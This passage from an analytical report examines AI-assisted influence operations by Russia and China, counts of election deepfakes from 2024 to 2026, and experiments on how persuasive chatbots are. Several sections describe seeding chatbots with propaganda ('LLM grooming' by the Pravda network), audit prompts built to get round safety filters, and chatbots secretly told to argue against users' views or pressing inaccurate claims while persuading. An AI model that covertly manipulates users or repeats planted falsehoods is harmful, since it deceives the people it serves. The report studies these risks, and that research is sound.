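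The French government was firmer than its own investigators about Russia's role. The Foreign Ministry stated in *France strongly condemns Russian actors and their intermediaries* (2025) that Russia had created the group, while VIGINUM described Yury Khoroshenky, whom others accuse of financing and coordinating it, only as a "potential officer" of the GRU's Unit 29155. Ukrainian intelligence says the unit paid for the group's servers and AI tools. Ukraine has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the US Treasury has also linked the GRU to Dougan's servers.

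### Doppelganger and Operation Overload

The Russian campaign Doppelganger clones the websites of news outlets such as Le Monde, Der Spiegel and Bild, and publishes false articles on the copies at near-identical web addresses. Copying a page's design takes only ordinary web skills, so AI plays a supporting role. OpenAI caught the operators using its models, and the US Justice Department said in September 2024 that they had made some of their advertisements with AI. The department seized 32 web domains and named the Russian companies responsible, so this is one of the better attributed campaigns. The operators moved to new addresses within days.

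Operation Overload sends false content directly to fact-checkers. Agence France-Presse and Antibot4Navalny, a group that tracks Russian bots, first described it in January 2024. Recorded Future (2024) reports that the operators had approached more than 800 media and research organisations, apparently to use up fact-checkers' time. In *Operation Overload*, its third report on the campaign, the Finnish software company CheckFirst counted over 700 emails and nearly 600 pieces of false content since September 2024.

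This campaign uses AI mostly to imitate voices. In one video, the operators took real footage of a French academic, Isabelle Bourdon, discussing a prize, and cloned her voice so that she seemed to talk about the German elections. Investigators could prove the video was fake without detection software because the original was on her university's YouTube channel. That method will not work on a fully synthetic video. ISD's *Stolen voices* examined 135 items from early 2025 and found that the operators had impersonated more than 80 organisations in three months. ISD calls the campaign Russia-aligned, which is a weaker claim than naming the organisation that runs it.

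This campaign's reach is hard to establish, partly because its operators also fake reach. Thirteen TikTok accounts drew three million views before the platform demoted them, according to Reader Supported News' *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools*. In September 2026 the campaign turned to the US midterms, with videos of deepfaked celebrities, including Robert De Niro, Julia Roberts and Cher, urging people not to vote for Democrats. The Insider's *Russia's Matryoshka bots impersonate celebrities in new campaign targeting U.S. midterms* (2026) reports that Antibot4Navalny had found 16 of the videos, carrying the CNN logo.

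Bloomberg found that the operators were using bots to inflate view counts, which made some of the posts look very popular, according to Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026). A clip could gain 200,000 views in its first hour and then no more, with almost no likes or reposts. The inflated figures may impress the operators' employers and may also draw journalists into covering a video that hardly anyone watched.

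The midterm videos are a rare case in which public evidence and a secret assessment appeared within weeks of each other. Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026) reports that Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes described a classified report, according to which Moscow was using AI to discredit candidates. Both are Democrats, and the videos attacked their party, but outside researchers had already published examples of the kind of activity they described. Seven months earlier, Tulsi Gabbard had told Warner that no intelligence so far had shown a threat to the elections.

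Graphika's *Cheap Tricks*, which covers campaigns including CopyCop, Doppelganger, Overload and Spamouflage, similarly concludes that AI increased the speed and scale of production while the quality stayed low.

### Meliorator

In July 2024 the US Justice Department announced that it had seized two web domains and searched 968 accounts on X belonging to a Russian bot farm. The operators used software called Meliorator, which created fictional people in bulk, with biographies and photographs, and had them post and repeat messages suited to their characters. US, Canadian and Dutch agencies published a technical description at the same time.

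According to the department, a deputy editor-in-chief at RT organised the software's development from early 2022, and an officer of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, later ran the operation with the Kremlin's approval and money. The investigators had the software and the registration records, so they did not have to guess from the posts' style whether the accounts were automated. This makes the case the strongest public evidence for a Russian state role in an AI-assisted bot farm. It is weaker evidence of the campaign's effect, because the department did not estimate how many real users saw or believed the posts.

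Outside investigators seldom get records like these and may have to rely on coincidences in timing. The fake Scottish accounts stopped posting when Iran's internet went down, which was a good clue. In 2026, viral posts claimed that Ukrainian drone strikes on data centres belonging to Yandex, a Russian technology company, had likewise silenced Russian accounts among supporters of Donald Trump, Germany's AfD and Reform UK. Graphika checked those communities and found no notable change, according to its page for *Same Schmitz, Different Day*.

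### Do chatbots repeat the Pravda network?

The Pravda network may target AI systems more than it uses them. VIGINUM exposed it in February 2024 as a system of more than 190 websites. It only republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, and it put out about 3.6 million articles in 2024. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, warned in February 2025 that the sites seemed designed to influence chatbots rather than human readers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). Researchers call this "LLM grooming", after the large language models (LLMs) that chatbots run on.

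A month later, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) reported in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time in a NewsGuard audit of 15 false narratives. According to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*, the chatbots repeated the claim in 33.5% of answers, debunked it in 48.2% and gave an inconclusive answer in 18.2%.

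Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found that chatbots supported false claims far less often. On 22 April 2025 they asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions, eight times each, half the time from Manchester and half from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim. The chatbots cited a Pravda site in 34 answers (8%), and only four of those used the link to support the falsehood.

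The wording of the questions probably explains much of the difference. Alyukov and colleagues say that NewsGuard used obscure prompts designed to get round safety filters. A chatbot is more likely to go along with a falsehood when the question assumes it than when the question asks whether it is true. Alyukov and colleagues borrowed five prompts from NewsGuard but added three about claims that reputable media had widely debunked, and a chatbot with a search engine should answer those three correctly.

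The choice of chatbots also matters. Gemini supported falsehoods in 13.5% of its answers, or 14 of the 21 cases, and without it the overall figure would have been about 2%. NewsGuard tested six more products than the academics did. The academics also ran their test nearly seven weeks after the audit appeared. By then the companies had had time to block the sites, and a search for one of NewsGuard's examples could turn up NewsGuard's own debunking.

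The academics' criticism that NewsGuard conflated repeating a claim with flagging it as false is less convincing, because The Decoder's breakdown puts debunked claims in a separate category. The criticism could still apply to answers that repeated a claim with some caution, but outsiders can't check because NewsGuard did not publish its full prompts or scoring rules.

Both teams asked only about Russian falsehoods, so neither percentage estimates how often ordinary people get Russian propaganda from a chatbot. The 33% is best read as showing how chatbots respond under pressure, and the 5% as showing how they respond to mostly plain questions. The 5% also rests on only 13 questions, and asking each one eight times tests the chatbots' consistency but doesn't cover more subjects.

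The two teams also disagree about the cause. Alyukov and colleagues blame "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little, so a search finds whatever is there. Almost all the citations of Pravda sites came from Copilot, and they appeared almost entirely in answers to very specific questions, such as those about supposed biological laboratories in Armenia. If the network had broadly corrupted the models, its sites should have turned up on popular subjects too.

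But an operator can deliberately exploit a void by publishing thousands of articles about something nobody else covers. Alyukov and colleagues accept that some voids may be artificial. Lawfare similarly describes Storm-1516's stories reaching chatbots as a side effect of wide circulation. Both teams tested finished products, most of them connected to web search, so their results do not separate what a model learned in training from what it retrieved that day.

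The evidence that the Pravda sites are meant to influence AI models is thinner than headlines suggested. Sadeghi and Blachez quote Dougan telling a Moscow audience that, by pushing Russian narratives, "we can actually change worldwide AI". This shows that one pro-Russian propagandist had this aim, but Dougan's network is CopyCop, so his remark doesn't establish the purpose of the Pravda sites. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a European language model whose developers excluded the Pravda sites from its training data, citing the one-third figure among their reasons.

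### China: newsreaders, a fake endorsement and a sales pitch

China's best-known operation is Spamouflage, which US prosecutors and Meta linked in 2023 to a unit of the Ministry of Public Security. In late 2022 Graphika found Spamouflage accounts promoting videos from "Wolf News", an outlet whose newsreaders were AI avatars. The avatars came from Synthesia, a British company that sells AI presenters for training films, and Graphika identified them because the same faces appeared in other customers' videos. None of the Wolf News clips it found had more than about 300 views.

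On the day of Taiwan's presidential election in January 2024, Spamouflage posted audio in which Terry Gou, the founder of the electronics firm Foxconn, seemed to endorse another candidate. Gou had dropped out of the race the previous November and had made no such endorsement. Microsoft judged that the operators had probably made the recording with AI, and said it was the first time it had seen a state-backed group use AI content to try to influence a foreign election. YouTube removed the clip before it reached many people.

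The timing helped the operation, since a denial on polling day has little time to spread. Microsoft's account is evidence that an operation whose attribution is fairly secure made a serious attempt to influence a real election. However, Microsoft judged only that the audio was probably AI-generated, and it found little evidence that the Chinese campaigns it described had swayed opinion.

GoLaxy, a Chinese company with roots in a state research institute, seemed to offer a much more ambitious system. Researchers at Vanderbilt University obtained some of its internal documents, which Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) covered that August. The documents describe how the system gathers social media data, builds profiles of individuals and uses AI to write messages aimed at them, which realistic fake accounts deliver. The company had collected profiles of 117 members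 of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other prominent Americans.

The profiles are the strongest evidence that GoLaxy did work on the United States, but they show data collection, and the documents do not show that the company ran a campaign there. The researchers concluded that GoLaxy had already worked on influence campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan. This is plausible, but it rests largely on the company's own papers, and a firm seeking government contracts has good reason to describe its product as finished and successful. GoLaxy denied running bot networks or psychological profiling. No one has published a set of posts from the system that outsiders could examine the way Icard and colleagues examined CopyCop's articles.

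The Chinese operations that outsiders caught in 2026 were simpler. Graphika's *Deepfakes, Noise, and Doubt* describes Tumblr accounts that published AI-generated articles attacking candidates before Tibetan exiles elected a parliament in February. The articles appeared simultaneously in English and Tibetan, and Graphika attributed the accounts to Spamouflage with high confidence. A model that can write passable Tibetan is more useful there than more posts in English, because a propaganda office might struggle to hire Tibetan writers and the exile electorate is small enough that a few thousand readers would matter.

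## How much AI-made deception appeared in the elections officials worried about?

In most elections since 2023, researchers have found few AI-made fakes. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, counted 16 that spread widely during the 2024 general election. A review of 78 uses of AI in elections worldwide that year found that half were not deceptive. In the US midterms of November 2026, by contrast, campaigns and their allies spent $187 million promoting advertisements made with AI. That is the largest figure on record, but the advertisements were domestic, while most official warnings are about hostile states.

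### The British general election of 2024

The Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) followed AI in elections throughout 2024 and published its first briefing in May, weeks before the British vote. According to TechInformed, the researchers found AI interference in 19 of the 112 national elections held since January 2023, or about 17%. Interference in some of the other 93 may have gone undetected because fewer people were looking for it. An election with one fake recording also counts the same as one with hundreds.

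The briefing found no clear evidence that results had differed significantly from what the polls predicted. Comparing results with polls is a weak test, because polls are often wrong by several points, which is more than anyone would expect a fake clip to shift the vote. A fake that spread early in a campaign would also have changed the polls.

CETaS reported 16 confirmed viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the British election and 11 in the European Parliament and French elections combined, according to the IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI-generated content impacted recent European elections* (2024). Feeney's *Facing Fakes* describes two fakes that circulated during the British campaign. One seemed to show Wes Streeting, a senior Labour politician, calling his colleague Diane Abbott a "silly woman" on television. In the other, Luke Akehurst, Labour's candidate in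 North Durham, appeared to mock his constituents in crude language.

Both foreign and domestic actors were involved. In *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute*, Stockwell told MPs in January 2025 that networks linked to the Russian government had used xenophobic AI-generated images on Facebook pages to push pro-Kremlin positions to British voters. He said domestic users had made deepfakes of politicians to troll others and run fake bot accounts to promote their preferred party. His evidence doesn't show how many of the 16 cases were foreign.

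CETaS worked from published material and counted only fakes that went viral, a sensible threshold because a fake that nobody sees can't mislead anyone. Its count leaves out clips shared in private WhatsApp groups, and it would miss ten thousand AI-written comments that each had a few readers. Text is the hardest to count, because a competent model's political comment looks much like a person's.

### Starmer, Khan and Biden

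The best-known British fake appeared too early to be included in the count of 16. On the first day of Labour's conference in October 2023, an X user calling himself "El Borto" posted a recording in which Keir Starmer, then leader of the opposition, seemed to swear at an aide over a forgotten iPad. The recording had well over a million views and several news sites picked it up, according to UK Election Analysis' *Shitposting meets Generative Artificial Intelligence and 'deep fakes'*. Labour complained that X refused to take it down.

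"El Borto" is a pseudonym, but the word "shitposting", which means posting crude or provocative material to amuse or annoy, suggests a motive. Nothing published links the recording to a foreign state. The recording appeared in the same month as McCallum's warning about deepfakes, and it fits his remark that the people using them need not be hostile governments.

In November 2023, a faked recording of Sadiq Khan, the mayor of London, circulated before the Remembrance weekend commemorations, when a large pro-Palestinian march was also planned in the city. In it, he seemed to make inflammatory remarks about the weekend. Khan later said that it had nearly caused serious disorder. Nobody has publicly identified its maker. A count of election fakes could easily leave the recording out, because the danger was street violence and the mayoral election was still six months away.

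Investigators found out who was behind the most famous American fake. In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received phone calls in which a copy of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* reports that a political consultant hired a New Orleans street magician, who made the audio in 20 minutes for $1. The consultant, Steve Kramer, had worked for a rival Democratic candidate and said he wanted to draw attention to the dangers of AI. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American phone networks, fined him $6 million. A New Hampshire jury acquitted him of the criminal charges in June 2025.

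Kramer had the robocall delivered directly to people's phones, so it reached its audience, which most operations on social media fail to do. The calls also left a trail through the phone companies, whereas an anonymous account on X leaves much less for outsiders to follow. The message was implausible, because it could only work if a voter believed that the president was phoning to ask them to stay at home.

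### Seventy-eight deepfakes

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan analysed every case in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in the 2024 elections. They judged whether each case was meant to deceive, then estimated what the deceptive ones would have cost to make without AI.

The study found no deceptive intent in 39 of the 78 cases. In one, a candidate in California who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a clone of it to speak to voters. In another, journalists in Venezuela used AI newsreaders to avoid reprisals from the government. Four of the other 39 cases were financial scams that used politicians' faces, which leaves 35 attempts at political deception in a year when almost two billion people were due to vote.

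Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that anyone could have made each deceptive item without AI for a few hundred dollars at most, using an actor, a voice impersonator or ordinary editing software. One video in the database turned out to feature a hired actor and no AI. They also cite the News Literacy Project, which found that "cheap fakes", meaning material edited or miscaptioned without AI, appeared seven times as often as AI-made content in misinformation about the 2024 US election. In Bangladesh, cheap fakes outnumbered AI-made content by more than 20 to one.

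The cost argument is weaker for large numbers of messages than for a single video. A few hundred dollars is trivial for one fake speech, but it would not pay writers to hold ten thousand separate conversations, which a model can now do cheaply. WIRED's database contained the AI uses that journalists notice, mostly pictures, audio and video. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that it may have many gaps, but point out that a similar list from the German Marshall Fund, which started earlier, had only 133 entries. They were also assessing their own forecast, because they had predicted before the elections that AI would not cause a wave of misinformation. They published their data, so others can check their judgements about intent.

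### Meta's one per cent

In December 2024 Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that the risks from AI "did not materialize in a significant way" on the company's platforms. He said AI content on elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of the misinformation that Meta's fact-checking partners rated during the year's major elections, according to Axios' *Elections dodge deepfake threat* (2024).

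People often repeat this as the AI share of election misinformation, as in PetaPixel's headline *Meta Claims AI Content Was Less than 1% of Election Misinformation* (2024). But as Clegg worded it, the figure compares AI content about politics or social issues with all fact-checked misinformation, which would include a false cancer cure or a celebrity death hoax. The AI share of political misinformation alone could therefore have been higher than 1%.

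The figure also does not measure reach, and PetaPixel noted that Clegg did not discuss how many people had seen the AI content. If one fake had a million views and a hundred false captions had fifty each, the fake would be about 1% of the items but more than 99% of the views. Fact-checkers also choose what to examine, and they rated only material on Meta's services, so the fake Starmer outburst on X would not have counted. Meta also makes an AI image generator and had reason to welcome a low number.

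Still, CETaS, Kapoor and Narayanan, and Meta looked in different places, and all found little. CETaS found far more AI disinformation in the US presidential election than in the other elections it had studied, but called the volume "still relatively moderate", as quoted in Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections?* DIGIT reported that the American cases included bot farms that imitated voters. The security researcher Bruce Schneier told PolitiFact that two of the biggest falsehoods of the campaign's last weeks, about immigrants eating pets and about hurricane relief, spread without much help from AI. The elections most often cited as exceptions are Slovakia's in 2023 and Romania's in 2024.

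### Better fakes and fewer counts in 2025

Researchers know less about 2025, although more than 100 national elections were due that year. CIVICUS's *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation* reports that no comprehensive data exists on that year's election deepfakes because news coverage of them fell. Most counts start from news reports, so a low total for 2025 might mean only that journalists had lost interest in deepfakes.

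Stockwell (2025), in *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots*, described what had changed but gave no new tally. He found AI in financial scams, attempts to reduce turnout and disinformation that was harder to debunk. Some political parties were also misusing AI tools.

One of the better-made fakes appeared during Ireland's presidential election that October. Three days before the vote, late on the night of a television debate, a video imitated the main evening news of RTÉ, the national broadcaster. In it, a real presenter, Sharon Ní Bheoláin, seemed to announce that the candidate Catherine Connolly had withdrawn (Culloty, 2025, *EDMO Ireland comments on AI-generated election disinformation*).

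The Starmer recording was embarrassing, but the Irish video gave Connolly's supporters a reason not to vote at all, though she still won. Trinity College Dublin's *Generative AI poses major threat to democracy* reports that the video drew tens of thousands of views on Facebook before Meta removed it. That was a small fraction of the Starmer clip's audience. Ireland's Electoral Commission told RTÉ that it noticed the video the same evening and reported it through channels agreed with the platforms in advance.

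Five days after Ireland voted, the Netherlands held a parliamentary election in which some of the AI fakes came from politicians. The Week's *Believe it when AI see it* lists parties and candidates among the people making deepfakes. Geert Wilders, who leads the far-right Party for Freedom, apologised after reporters revealed that two of his MPs were behind a Facebook page of AI images attacking a rival.

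Foreign operations also used AI. Before Moldova's parliamentary election in September 2025, an undercover BBC reporter joined a Russian-funded network that paid ordinary Moldovans to post propaganda and told them to write it with ChatGPT. The network relied on these people for distribution, which automated accounts usually do badly.

Operation Overload and CopyCop were both active in Germany, which voted in February 2025, but the people investigating them counted videos and websites rather than AI fakes in the campaign. Democracy Reporting International, which monitored Germany's vote and five other national elections in the EU between 2023 and 2025, found that X had changed more than any other platform because its owner, Elon Musk, was using it to campaign. He did so under his own name and to a very large audience, so a count of deepfakes would miss one of the larger changes in what German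 voters saw online.

Before Canada's April 2025 election, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security judged it "very unlikely", or roughly 10–30%, that disinformation or any AI-enabled cyber activity would fundamentally undermine the vote (*Cyber threats to Canada's democratic process*, 2025). "Fundamentally undermine" is a high bar. Even if the chance was one in five, an election would avoid that outcome four times out of five, so a calm result tells us little about whether the forecast was right. The agency did make clear how much harm it had in mind, which speeches about AI and elections rarely do.

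### The British votes of May 2026

The main public figure for the local and devolved elections of May 2026 comes from an Opinium poll of 2,005 adults, conducted for the think tank Demos between 30 April and 6 May. In the poll, 30% said they had seen a deepfake or other AI-generated item about a candidate or politician online in the run-up to the elections, according to a report in The Independent cited in *Are deepfakes a threat to democracy?* (Black, 2026). Demos estimated that this represented about 16.5 million people and spoke of a "democratic emergency".

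The poll measured how many people think they have seen this material, which the earlier counts could not. But it relied on people recognising AI. Someone who believed a good fake would not have reported it, while someone who wrongly suspected a genuine clip would have. The question also covered every kind of AI-generated item, so a cartoon of the prime minister riding a dinosaur would count along with a forged confession. It is plausible that 16.5 million people saw something AI-made about a politician, but the poll does not show how many were deceived.

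Respondents most often named the leaders of Labour and Reform UK as the people in the fakes, according to Cooke (2026). This could be because fakers targeted them most or because people remember their faces better. The Electoral Commission has begun a pilot project to detect deepfakes and map the scale of the problem, which could eventually provide a count that doesn't depend on memory. When the project started, the Commission expected no findings for at least six months. In Scotland, the main public allegation of foreign interference was VIGINUM's case against the Israeli firm BlackCore.

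### The American midterms

American researchers had an easier job in 2026 because political advertising leaves records. The Wesleyan Media Project, an academic group that tracks campaign advertising, lists advertisements that AI tools generated or enhanced. By 4 September it had found at least 164, costing $80 million, most of them pro-Republican (*At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle*, 2026). Six weeks later the list had grown to 220 advertisements costing $137 million (Greenwood, *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*, 2026).

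After the vote, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reported the final total, citing the journalism institute Poynter. The total was more than 3,000 times the amount spent in the 2024 cycle, which implies that campaigns spent only about $60,000 on such ads then. Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the 2026 ads.

Most of the money paid for showing the advertisements, since making them with AI is cheap, so spending is a better guide to reach than the number of videos. A campaign with half a million dollars can put its video in front of voters during the evening news, while a foreign operator posting from new accounts can't be sure anyone will watch.

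Some of the content was plainly misleading. Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026) quotes The New York Times as reporting that Republican groups used AI to make opponents appear beside divisive figures such as Hillary Clinton. A doctored photograph could mislead voters in the same way. The Wesleyan list also includes advertisements that AI only enhanced, so the $187 million does not measure deception.

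*Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that more than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no notice telling viewers that AI had been used. The United States has no federal rules on AI in political advertising (Dale Leal, 2026, *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*), and state laws are a patchwork (Franz and Ridout, 2026, *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI-generated political ads*).

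Russian operators were active in the same campaign, with Operation Overload's fake celebrity videos and Storm-1516's accusation against a Senate candidate. These were real cases of the hostile-state activity officials described, but they were small compared with the domestic advertising.

The Texas Senate race between the Republican Ken Paxton and the Democrat James Talarico shows how little the amount of fakery reveals about the result. A deepfake in the race prompted Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, to report experts' fears that voters would start to doubt genuine footage too. Javaid (2026) notes in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that Talarico became one of the most deepfaked candidates in the country and won. His win doesn't justify the headline's claim that the ads didn't sway voters.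 Without the fakes, he might have won by more, or by less if they annoyed people who would otherwise have stayed at home into voting for him.

### What a count can establish

Each of these figures counts something different:

| Source and period | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CETaS, January 2023 to May 2024 | National elections with AI interference | 19 of 112 |
| CETaS, UK campaign of 2024 | Viral AI fakes | 16 |
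| Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024 | AI uses in WIRED's database | 78, including 35 political deceptions |
| Meta, 2024 | Fact-checked misinformation that was political and AI-made | Under 1% |
| Demos and Opinium, May 2026 | Adults who recalled AI content about a politician | 30% |
| Wesleyan Media Project, October 2026 | Advertisements made at least partly with AI | 220, costing $137 million |

The figures can't be added up or read as a trend. The 16 British cases of 2024 are fakes that researchers confirmed, while the 2026 figure of 16.5 million is an estimate of how many people remember seeing such material. Only the American advertising figures use a similar measure in two election cycles, and they show a very large rise.

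A count can show that AI-made deception was present, and if it includes views or spending, it can give some idea of reach. It is usually a minimum, and is most likely to miss private messages and AI-written text. By September 2026, Iran, China and groups in Israel were running agents that produced such text.

Even a complete count of fakes can't establish whether they affected votes. Wes Streeting, the target of one of the British fakes, kept his seat in 2024 by 528 votes. If the clip had lost him 300 votes, he would still have won and nobody would have known, while a loss of 600 would have unseated him. The count would include one viral video in either case.

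### Harm to candidates

Some of the clearest harm in the 2024 British election was to female politicians and didn't depend on votes. Stockwell told MPs that people had used AI to make pornographic deepfakes of these women, many of whom said they were distressed or felt sick. Such images can hurt the women they show even if few people see them, and their makers may have no interest in the election result. Stockwell warned that more cases could discourage women from standing, a loss that wouldn't show up in either the deepfake tally or the result.

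Stockwell also described the case of Mark Matlock, a real candidate who stood for Reform UK in 2024. His profile picture looked as though AI software had edited it, and rumours spread that he did not exist. He also received online abuse. Stockwell blamed exaggerated talk about AI and elections for creating an environment in which such theories could thrive.

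## Does AI-made propaganda change what people believe or do?

Experiments can test whether propaganda changes beliefs by comparing people who saw it with similar people who did not, whereas a count of deepfakes can't show whether anyone believed them. Experiments since 2021 have found that AI-written arguments change the minds of many people who read them or chat with a model, though most of the change fades within months. Outside experiments, few people give propaganda that much attention, and a detailed study of Russian Twitter accounts in 2016 found no detectable effect on votes. Awareness of fakes can itself do harm, because it helps politicians deny genuine recordings of themselves.

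### Reading an AI-written article

Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, began with six real articles that investigators had linked to covert campaigns, probably Iranian or Russian. One claimed that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the US-Mexico border wall. They gave GPT-3, which predates ChatGPT, a sentence or two containing each article's main point, along with three unrelated propaganda articles to imitate. In December 2021 they surveyed 8,221 American adults, who each read articles on two of the subjects and gave their views on all six.

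Among people who had not read an article on the subject, 24.4% agreed with the propaganda's main claim. Agreement was 43.5% among readers of GPT-3's versions and 47.4% among readers of the human-written originals. Two of GPT-3's 18 articles did not argue for the intended claim, and once the researchers discarded them, the gap was no longer statistically significant. When the researchers also gave GPT-3 a better-written prompt and counted only the best of its three articles on each subject, agreement reached 52.7%, higher than for the originals. But they chose the best articles using the survey results, which a propagandist would not have in advance.

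Later studies found similar results with other material. Wack and colleagues found that a Russian-linked site's AI-written articles were about as persuasive as the ones it had copied. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) describes three experiments with 4,829 people in which AI-written messages shifted opinion even on a carbon tax and an assault weapons ban, which divide Americans along party lines.

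The 19-point rise in Goldstein's experiment is large partly because most participants knew little about the claims. Participants also saw no opposing arguments and gave their opinions right after reading. A voter who has watched a candidate for ten years will be harder to persuade with one article. Goldstein told the news site The Debrief that nobody should assume a campaign is effective just because it uses AI.

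### Arguing with a chatbot

A model can also answer objections, which an article can't. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues for an average of nine minutes with one of 19 models instructed to persuade them. On a 0–100 scale of agreement with a policy, the average version of the chatbot moved participants 9.4 points further than a control group. Conversations with two OpenAI models were 41% and 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. Most known influence operations publish posts and articles, so the results for conversations overstate the effect those operations are likely to have.

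When the researchers gave models details such as a person's age, party and existing opinions, the effect rose by less than half a point. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that tailored messages were not clearly better than a generic one. They saw no clear gain from interaction either, but Hackenburg's team, with a very large sample, found one with two different models.

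Hackenburg's team found that telling models to offer facts and evidence helped most, making them 27% more persuasive than models told only to be persuasive. These models were also less accurate. About 81% of claims across all the models were accurate, but for a newer version of GPT-4o the share fell from 78% to 62% when the team told it to offer facts. The team estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, with nearly 30% of its claims inaccurate.

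When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but persuaded no more people. The models' errors seem to be a by-product of making so many claims, not the source of their persuasiveness. Telling models to use facts doesn't always help either. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that the same instruction made GPT models substantially less persuasive but Claude and Grok more persuasive.

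Hackenburg's team also made a small version of Meta's Llama more persuasive by training a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive, then using that reply each time. This raised Llama's effect from about 6 points to about 9, level with a much larger commercial model. Operators who download open models to avoid the AI companies' monitoring could do the same if they had enough past conversations to train on, though the researchers used more than 56,000.

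Science published this study in December 2025, on the same day that Nature published one by Hause Lin and colleagues in which chatbots argued for candidates. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, brief chats moved voters in three countries towards the candidate they liked less. Americans who leaned towards Trump moved about 4 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, while opposition voters in Canada and Poland moved about 10 points. The participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effects might differ in a real campaign (Nature Asia, 2025).

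### Better than the experts, if it can talk fast

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, offered them cash prizes, and hired professional canvassers from a fundraising firm. The 6,923 people they tried to persuade did not know whether they were talking to a person or a model. AI moved opinion 4.6 points more than the debaters and 5.9 points more than the canvassers. None of the 275 human persuaders in the paper's first two studies had an estimated effect above the AI average.

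The AI's advantage came from writing more and writing faster. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had spent eight hours studying its methods.

An AI posing as a Scottish nationalist will soon be found out if it replies within a second with 300 words and a dozen statistics. To stay hidden, it would have to write at human speed and give up its advantage over the experts. But it would still match trained debaters, and it could hold thousands of conversations at once.

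People in the 2026 study were also poor at noticing false claims. Whether they thought the other side had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were inaccurate. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion.

The effects faded over time. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 study, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 at a follow-up five to ten months later, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A campaign trying to change an election result this way would need to reach voters in the final weeks or contact them repeatedly.

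The main results use different measures, so the size of one effect can't be compared directly with another:

| Study | People | What they did | Immediate effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldstein and colleagues, 2024 | 8,221 | Read an AI-written article | 19 points more people agreed |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | 76,977 | Argued with a chatbot | 9.4 points on a 100-point scale |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | 6,923 | Argued with a chatbot or an expert | 12.9 points for AI, 7.3 for people, on the same scale |
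| Chen and colleagues, 2026, first survey | 12,988 | Argued with a chatbot | 14 to 20 points more people agreed |

Chen's team also showed some participants a real campaign video of up to a minute. It raised support for a policy on immigrants' college fees by 13.5 points, compared with 20.3 for the chatbots. A chatbot that gets several minutes of someone's time has an obvious advantage, but a campaign can show a video to people who would never agree to argue about politics with a machine.

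### Eight weeks of quiet persuasion

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested AI persuasion on people who were free to talk about other things. They built a chatbot service similar to ChatGPT and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After a month, one group's chatbot was secretly instructed to argue against the user's own view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. For eight weeks, it could do so only when the subject came up naturally, for example in a chat about jobs.

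The covert arguments moved opinion by only 0.034 standard deviations. At the end of the study, the researchers had some participants who had used an ordinary chatbot hold one openly persuasive conversation about basic income. That conversation moved their opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. The researchers estimate that in a ballot on the proposal, eight weeks of covert arguments would have shifted the vote by about 1 point, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the single conversation would have shifted it by 21 points.

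One reason is that the subject rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the people in the covert group had seen a mention of basic income. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the service, which raised the share to 60%. But rarity can't explain the whole difference, because even if the entire effect came from that 60%, it would be only about 0.06 standard deviations for each person who saw a mention. Passing remarks are also much less persuasive than arguments.

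Covert persuasion worked better when people had another reason to discuss the subject. In a separate test, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed to present it favourably. Opinions moved by 0.17 standard deviations, and more than half of that shift remained three weeks later.

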